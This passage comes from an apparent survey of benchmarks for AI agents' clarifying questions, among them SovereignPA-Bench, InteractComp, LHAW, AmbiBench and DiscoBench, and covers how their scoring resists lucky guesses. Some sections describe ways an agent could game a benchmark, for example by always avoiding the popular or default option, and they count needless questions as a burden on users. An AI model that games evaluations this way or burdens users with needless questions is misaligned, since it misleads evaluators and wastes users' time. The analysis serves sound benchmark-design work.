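*SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) includes controls and counts needless questions. It tests personal agents that book hotels, flights and other services. Its 1,920 tasks come from 192 situations, each with a control version and nine variants that each change one thing. In the control, the agent's memory contains the user's preference, for example that a hotel must be within a mile of the centre, so asking about it is needless. In the ambiguous variant, the memory records that the user hasn't decided and wants the agent to ask before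 booking.

The user's rules also make some other questions necessary, such as asking for consent before sharing a phone number or for approval above a certain price. Every remaining question counts as burden. To succeed, a system must make the right booking, disclose no personal details unnecessarily, get all required permissions and report truthfully. The table shows three simple rule-based programs and five of the 17 language models that Liu tested.

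| Agent | Success | Needless questions per task | Required questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that asks only when required | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Program that always asks | 100% | 2.12 | 100% |
| Program that never asks | 51% | 0 | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 82% | 0.03 | 82% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 53% | 0.17 | 70% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 33% | 2.44 | 66% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 28% | 0.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 12% | 2.84 | 23% |

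The two programs both have a success rate of 100%, although one of them asks the user two needless questions per task. Among the language models, those that succeeded more often asked fewer needless questions, with a rank correlation of −0.67. Part of this correlation comes from small models that got stuck in loops. Two thirds of Qwen3.5-2B's needless questions repeated one it had already asked. When Liu counted only distinct questions, the correlation was −0.56.

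*FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of business requests with many unstated requirements, shows the opposite pattern. All 18 systems spent 60–69% of their questions on matters that no requirement covered. Systems that asked more of these irrelevant questions delivered better results (a correlation of 0.75) because they also uncovered more of the real requirements. The share of a system's questions that were relevant was not clearly related to the quality of its work. A success score on such tasks therefore rewards a system for asking about everything.

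SovereignPA-Bench also shows why counting questions can't replace per-intent scoring. The language models asked about the undecided preference in only 46% of the ambiguous tasks, yet they made the right choice about as often as in the control. Each situation has one hidden answer, and in 54% of them the user wants the feature. Compared with the control, the share of right choices fell from 45% to 33% when the user wanted the feature and rose from 51% to 67% when the user didn't, so the errors and the lucky guesses nearly cancelled out.

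### One combined score or separate numbers?

A combined score makes it harder for a developer to advertise a high success rate without mentioning how many questions the system asked. It also gives developers a single ranking of systems and a target for training. Elfeki and colleagues' Ask-F1 score combines the share of a system's questions that are relevant (precision) with the share of the missing information that it obtains (recall). Suppose a system asks 50 questions, but only four are relevant, and those four obtain four of the five missing facts. Its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%.

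Every combined score sets a tradeoff between mistakes and interruptions, but in Ask-F1 that tradeoff is implicit. On Elfeki and colleagues' programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an Ask-F1 of 29.9%, below GPT-5.4's 35.6%, because only a quarter of its questions were relevant. But it obtained more of the missing information and completed 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 1.3% for GPT-5.4. A user who cares mainly about finished work would rank Claude Opus 4.6 higher.

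An explicit penalty for questions is easier to criticise, but someone still has to choose it. Liu keeps success and burden separate because only the user can say how many interruptions are worth accepting to prevent a leak of personal details. Berant and colleagues instead state the penalty in the instructions so that a system can adapt to it. After training for this purpose, Gemma 2 9B asked questions in 55% of conversations when there was no penalty and in 18% when each question lost it 20 points out of 100. Gemini-2.5-Flash, without such training, asked more often under the penalty, in 50% of conversations instead of 24%. A low combined score can therefore mean that a system asks bad questions or that it didn't take the penalty into account.

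Separate numbers for success and needless questions are the better default for a public benchmark, because its readers have different users and stakes. A combined score suits a developer who knows how much an interruption matters in a particular product. Separate numbers also let readers calculate the trade-off at which a ranking changes. In Liu's table, GLM-4.7-Flash's success rate is 5 percentage points higher than gpt-oss-20B's, but it asks 2.4 more needless questions per task. It is the better choice only for a user who would accept one more needless question per task to gain about 2 percentage points of success.

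## What other ways are there to keep lucky guesses from counting?

Most benchmarks of ambiguous requests store one hidden intent per request, and repeating the run doesn't expose a guess, so designers have tried other safeguards. Some write requests for which a guess rarely matches the answer key. Others score the decision to ask for clarification, check how the system reached its answer, or deduct points for wrong answers. Under most of these safeguards, a system that never asks can still earn points.

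### Choosing an unpopular target

*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) stores an unpopular meaning as the key instead of the popular one. Its annotators paired a little-known target with a popular distractor that resembles it, then wrote a question using only features the two share. One question describes a team sport in which players take turns hitting a projectile at over 100 mph while the other side tries to intercept it in the air. The target is Hornussen, a Swiss sport in which the hitter launches a puck with a long rod and the defenders stop it with wooden boards, but the description also seems to fit baseball.

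The benchmark has 210 questions, 139 in English and 71 in Chinese. In each of up to ten rounds, the system can search the web, ask the simulated user a question or give its final answer. The user knows the target's distinctive features but replies only "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The system therefore learns nothing by asking "Could you tell me more?" and has to ask about a particular feature, such as whether the players hit a ball.

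Deng and colleagues tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025. These are the percentages of correct answers for five of them:

| Model | Search only | Questions only | Search and questions | All features given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.5 | 25.2 | 13.7 | 67.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.8 | 12.9 | 10.0 | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8.3 | 15.2 | 11.7 | 65.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.3 | 15.7 | 7.5 | 59.1 |
| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 40.9 |

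No model in the table reached 10% without asking, so lucky guesses are rare when the target is unpopular. But the scores hardly rose when the models could both search and ask. Four of the five did better without the search tool, probably because they searched when they should have asked. In a smaller test on 50 questions, GPT-5's accuracy reached 40% when it had to ask at least eight questions before answering, compared with at most 20% when it could choose how many to ask.

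Models score low without asking questions partly because of how Deng and colleagues selected the items. They tried each item on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 without a simulated user, and revised it if at least two of the three models got it right. A newer model that tends to guess differently might get more of the answers right.

A system could also learn that the obvious answer is always wrong. Deng and colleagues' procedure revises any question with four or more candidate answers, so at most three remain. With two candidates, a system that finds both and rejects the obvious one passes every time without asking a clarifying question. With three, it passes half the time by choosing at random between the other two. If the correct answer were instead picked at random from the candidates, the system would pass 50% of the time with two candidates and 33% with three.

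The search-only scores suggest that the tested models weren't simply choosing the obscure candidate, and doing so would still require finding it first. But Deng and colleagues also recommend using the benchmark for training, with a reward for each correct answer, which could teach a system this habit. The system would then answer "Hornussen" to people who mean baseball. Making the popular candidate the target in a random share of the questions would remove the pattern. Per-intent scoring goes further, because it tests both candidates for every question.

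### Removing information and checking that it matters

In their benchmark LHAW, Pu and colleagues measure how often agents succeed at tasks with missing details. They start with complete tasks from the benchmarks MCP-Atlas (tool use), TheAgentCompany (office work) and SWE-Bench Pro (programming). They choose tasks on which agents already do reasonably well, so that later failures are more likely to come from the missing information. A language model then finds the important details in each task and deletes one or two of them.

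Pu and colleagues discard shortened tasks that have become clear requests for something else. Trial runs without questions sort the remaining variants into three classes:

- **Outcome-critical:** every run fails.
- **Divergent:** some runs succeed, but the runs end in different states.
- **Benign:** every run succeeds, so the agents can evidently work out the missing detail.

The final set has 285 variants, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. Pu and colleagues tested five models on the 100 variants from MCP-Atlas, with and without a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The table gives the range of the models' success rates.

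| Class | Without asking | With asking |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical (50 variants) | 8–14% | 52–76% |
| Divergent (30) | 53–77% | 63–87% |
| Benign (20) | 90–100% | 85–100% |

An agent that never asks can therefore do well on two of the classes, and the models' overall success rates without asking were 39–47%. The outcome-critical class protects well against lucky guesses, but a benchmark has to report it separately.

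The scoring rule also favours guessing, because a model gets credit for a variant if at least one of three runs succeeds. An agent that picks one of two meanings at random in each run and executes it perfectly would pass each variant 87.5% of the time.

Whether a variant is outcome-critical also depends on the model. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 solved none of the 31 outcome-critical variants and all 69 others without asking, so the classes appear to reflect its own runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the same 31 without asking, so it may easily guess some details that GPT-5.2 can't.

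Vague wording seems to prevent lucky passes better than deleting a detail. In one office task, the user wants a spreadsheet's header cells in the colour #87CEEB. Deleting the code leaves an instruction to change the background colour, while the vague version asks for "a specific shade of blue". In a test that started with 233 candidate variants, deletion produced 146 outcome-critical ones and vague wording produced 173. Pu and colleagues suggest that vague phrases lead agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, while an obvious gap may prompt them to ask.

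Pu and colleagues compare how well agents use questions by dividing the gain in success rate, in percentage points, by the number of questions asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both gained 32 points on MCP-Atlas, but Sonnet asked far fewer questions, so it gained 0.17 points per question compared with 0.07 for GPT-5.2. This measure doesn't penalise an agent for the questions it fails to ask. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest value in the study, 0.24, on the office tasks, where it asked questions in only 18% of runs and gained just 4.8 points.

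### Hiding many details at once

*AmbiBench*, the benchmark for phone agents, makes guessing harder by leaving several details out of one request. Suppose an agent has to assume m details, and gᵢ is the probability that it assumes detail i correctly. If the details are independent, its chance of satisfying the user completely is:

g₁ × g₂ × … × gₘ

For the hamburger meal with five burgers, six drinks and a choice of ice, a random guess has a 1/5 × 1/6 × 1/2 chance, or 1.7%, of getting everything right. Even an agent that gets each detail right 70% of the time gets three details right in only 34% of cases and six in 12%. These figures are too low if the details are related. For example, if people who order a large meal usually want a large drink, guessing the meal size correctly helps with guessing the drink size.

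The protection applies only to scores for complete success. A score based on the share of requirements met rises with each correct guess, so the random guesser in the burger example can expect 29%.

An agent can also pass by luck in phone apps because they often preselect an option. If the user wants the standard meal, an agent can succeed by leaving every setting alone. The benchmark therefore gives the user a non-default preference for every detail that the instruction may omit. For example, if the app preselects Coke, the user wants Coke Zero.

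This rule has the same weakness as an unpopular target, because an agent can learn to avoid the default. If each of the three choices in the burger example has a default, avoiding all three raises the chance of a perfect guess from 1 in 60 to 1 in 20 (1/4 × 1/5 × 1, with only one option left for ice).

The benchmark has 240 tasks in 25 apps, with instructions at four levels of clarity. AutoGLM, a phone agent that can't ask questions in this test, completed 65.2% of the tasks with the most detailed instructions and none of those with the vaguest. Some agents met a fair share of the requirements on vague tasks without completing any of those tasks, as the formula predicts for guessing.

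*AmbiBench* also checks directly for lucky passes. It reran the tasks with incomplete instructions that an agent called Fairy had completed, this time without letting Fairy ask questions. Fairy completed none of them and met only 23.8% of the requirements. Some successes might have disappeared in any rerun, but a drop from 100% to zero is strong evidence that Fairy had needed the answers to its questions.

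When a request has many hidden details, a benchmark can guard against lucky guesses with a single run, while per-intent scoring of every possible order would take 60 runs. This doesn't work for a request like the Gimme Shelter question, which leaves only one thing to guess.

### Scoring the decision to ask

A benchmark can avoid the problem of matching answers by scoring only whether the system asks when it should. Ivanova and colleagues test their kitchen robot this way with 1,000 pairs of instructions, one ambiguous and one clear. Each ambiguous instruction involves personal preference, common sense or safety. The robot should ask about preferences, such as which mug to use, but it should normally settle the other two types itself, such as by using a microwave-safe plate.

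As in Liang and colleagues' robot test, a set of more than one possible action counts as a request for help, so the robot doesn't have to write a question. The correct help rate is the share of tasks on which the robot correctly decides whether to ask for help.

A robot that never asks would be right on all the clear instructions and on the 58% of ambiguous ones that concern common sense or safety, or 79% of the 2,000 tasks. Ivanova and colleagues avoid this misleading total by reporting each type separately, which gives such a robot 0% on preferences. This was useful because the methods they tested tended to either always ask or never ask, whatever the type of instruction.

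Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to conversations in *ClarifyMT-Bench*. They wrote 1,020 ambiguous requests and continued each with six types of simulated user, producing 6,120 conversations of two or three turns. Each turn is labelled with whether the system should ask a clarifying question or answer, and the main score is the share of these decisions the system gets right.

All the opening requests are ambiguous, so a system that never asks fails every first turn. After the user's first reply, a system should generally answer two of the six types of user, those who give precise information and those who refuse to clarify. It should ask the other four again, because their replies are vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong. At this point, a system that never asks is right for about 33% of users, and one that always asks is right for about 67%. The ten models that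 Luo and colleagues tested averaged between 57.9% and 77.1%, so always asking would be competitive.

Labels of this kind give credit for a useless question if it comes at the right time. In *InteractComp*, on a sample of 50 of the benchmark's questions, GPT-4o-mini asked the simulated user 269 questions and GPT-5 asked 113. Deng and colleagues found that only 22% of GPT-4o-mini's questions were useful, compared with 38% of GPT-5's. On the full benchmark, GPT-4o-mini got 7.1% of the answers right. A score based only on the decision to ask would probably have ranked it above GPT-5.

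Luo and colleagues assess the wording of a sample of the questions. GPT-4.1 rated them from 0 to 5, and its ratings correlated with people's at 0.66. These ratings don't affect the main score, so a developer who trains a system on that score has no reason to improve its questions.

### Inspecting the route to a correct result

Another option is to keep the usual answer key but examine how the system reached a correct result. *AgentLens* compares a programming agent's run with other successful runs of the same task and also looks at the order of the work. It uses a program to label each action as exploration, implementation, verification or organisation, and deducts points for backtracking and blind retries.

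Overall, 10.7% of passing runs counted as lucky, but the share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% depending on the model. Some models moved by as many as five places when they were ranked by the quality of their process instead of their pass rate.

But an agent can still be guessing in a well-ordered run. If it assumes a list should be in descending order, makes one neat change and tests it, it would probably get a high score, even if it had no evidence that the user wanted that order.

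To catch a lucky guess, reviewers have to look for the moment when the meaning became clear, as EgoUseBench's reviewers did. In a sound run, a reply from the user or a fact from the environment rules out all but one meaning before the agent acts on it.

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar check into DiscoBench, a benchmark of 211 difficult search questions. Each question is a chain of smaller ones, called checkpoints, and one to three of these are ambiguous or contain a false statement. For example, one chain begins with an award-winning game by the Chinese studio Pathea, which could be *My Time at Portia* or *My Time at Sandrock*. If the agent asks, the simulated user names the award. If the agent picks the wrong game without asking, the mistake carries into the rest of the chain.

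When an agent answers an ambiguous checkpoint correctly without asking for clarification, the answer still counts towards the checkpoint pass rate, but it counts as a failure in a separate score for detecting ambiguity. A question counts as a success in that score only if it addresses the actual ambiguity.

Tao and colleagues compared three kinds of behaviour at 146 ambiguous checkpoints that all nine models in the comparison reached. The figures are averages over the models.

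| Behaviour | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|
| No question, at most three searches | 56.5% |
| No question, more than three searches | 51.9% |
| Search, then a question | 93.4% |

Eight of the nine models did worse when they searched repeatedly without asking than when they guessed after a few searches. The average difference is under five points, and some of the models' figures are based on fewer than 30 checkpoints. Agents may also search longer when a checkpoint is hard, so the extra searches didn't necessarily cause the failures. But Tao and colleagues plausibly suggest that agents that keep searching have often found several candidates and should have asked the user to choose, since an agent can't learn from a website which game this user has in mind.

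The first row also shows how often guesses succeed, since the agents passed more than half of the checkpoints without asking. Guessing helps less when checkpoints are chained, because an agent has to pass all of them. If each guess succeeds 56.5% of the time independently, an agent that never asks gets through one ambiguous checkpoint in 57% of cases, two in 32% and three in 18%. With DiscoBench's mix of chains, it could answer about 31% of the full questions if it did everything else perfectly. In practice, Qwen3.6-Max asked the fewest clarifying questions, 0.07 per task, and answered 12.3% of the full questions correctly. The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% correctly.

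### Penalising wrong answers

Under ordinary scoring, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, so a guess can only help. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that such scoring encourages language models to state falsehoods with confidence. They propose that benchmarks announce a confidence threshold t in the instructions and score each response as follows:

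- a correct answer earns 1 point
- "I don't know" earns 0 points
- a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points

If a system has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

The expected score is positive only if p is greater than t, so a system should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. On a request with two equally likely intents, a guess scores −1 on average, which is worse than declining. If the system can ask a question that leads to the right answer 95% of the time, asking scores 0.8 on average and is the best choice.

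For declining to score better than guessing, the threshold t has to be higher than the chance that a guess matches the key. If the key is picked at random from k intents, any t above 1/k is enough. If the key holds the popular meaning 70% of the time, t must be above 0.7. If it always holds the popular meaning, no penalty works, because a system that assumes this meaning is never marked wrong.

A penalty also deters guessing only if the system knows it is guessing. A system that misses the second meaning will be confident in its answer and risk the penalty. In *InteractComp*, Deng and colleagues asked the models how confident they were. The average gap between GPT-5's confidence and accuracy was 69 percentage points when it had to resolve the ambiguity itself, but only 21 when it received all the features. A penalty would have lowered its score without necessarily changing its behaviour.

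The penalty also can't separate lucky systems from competent ones if they all answer every request. A system with accuracy a then scores (a − t) / (1 − t), which ranks the systems in the same order as accuracy alone. The ranking changes only when some systems decline more often than others. A sound answer to another reasonable meaning of the request also loses as many points as an invented one, so the penalty makes a single answer key even more unfair.

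### Comparing the methods

The table compares these methods with per-intent scoring. The number of runs is the minimum for one result per request.

| Method | Cost | Data needed | Protection against guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpopular target | One run; careful writing of each item | A little-known target, a popular distractor and the features that distinguish them | Strong until systems learn to avoid the obvious answer |
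| Removed information | One run, plus several trial runs to classify each variant | Complete tasks that systems can already do | Strong for outcome-critical variants, but a different model may guess the missing detail |
| Many hidden details | One run | A full list of the user's requirements, with non-default values | Strong for complete success; weak for the share of requirements met |
| Decision to ask | One run; no final answer needed | A label that says when to ask | Strong against systems that never ask, if clear requests have a separate score; useless questions pass |
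| Inspection of the route | One run, plus an analysis of the transcript | Several successful runs, or labelled checkpoints | Weak if it checks only the quality of the work; strong if it looks for evidence of the user's meaning |
| Penalty for wrong answers | One run | A confidence threshold | Works only if the key varies and the system recognises its own uncertainty |
| Per-intent scoring | One run per intent, or one shared first response and a branch per intent | A list of intents, each with its own answer key | Strong with the all-intents score, where a fixed guess earns nothing; an average still gives partial credit |
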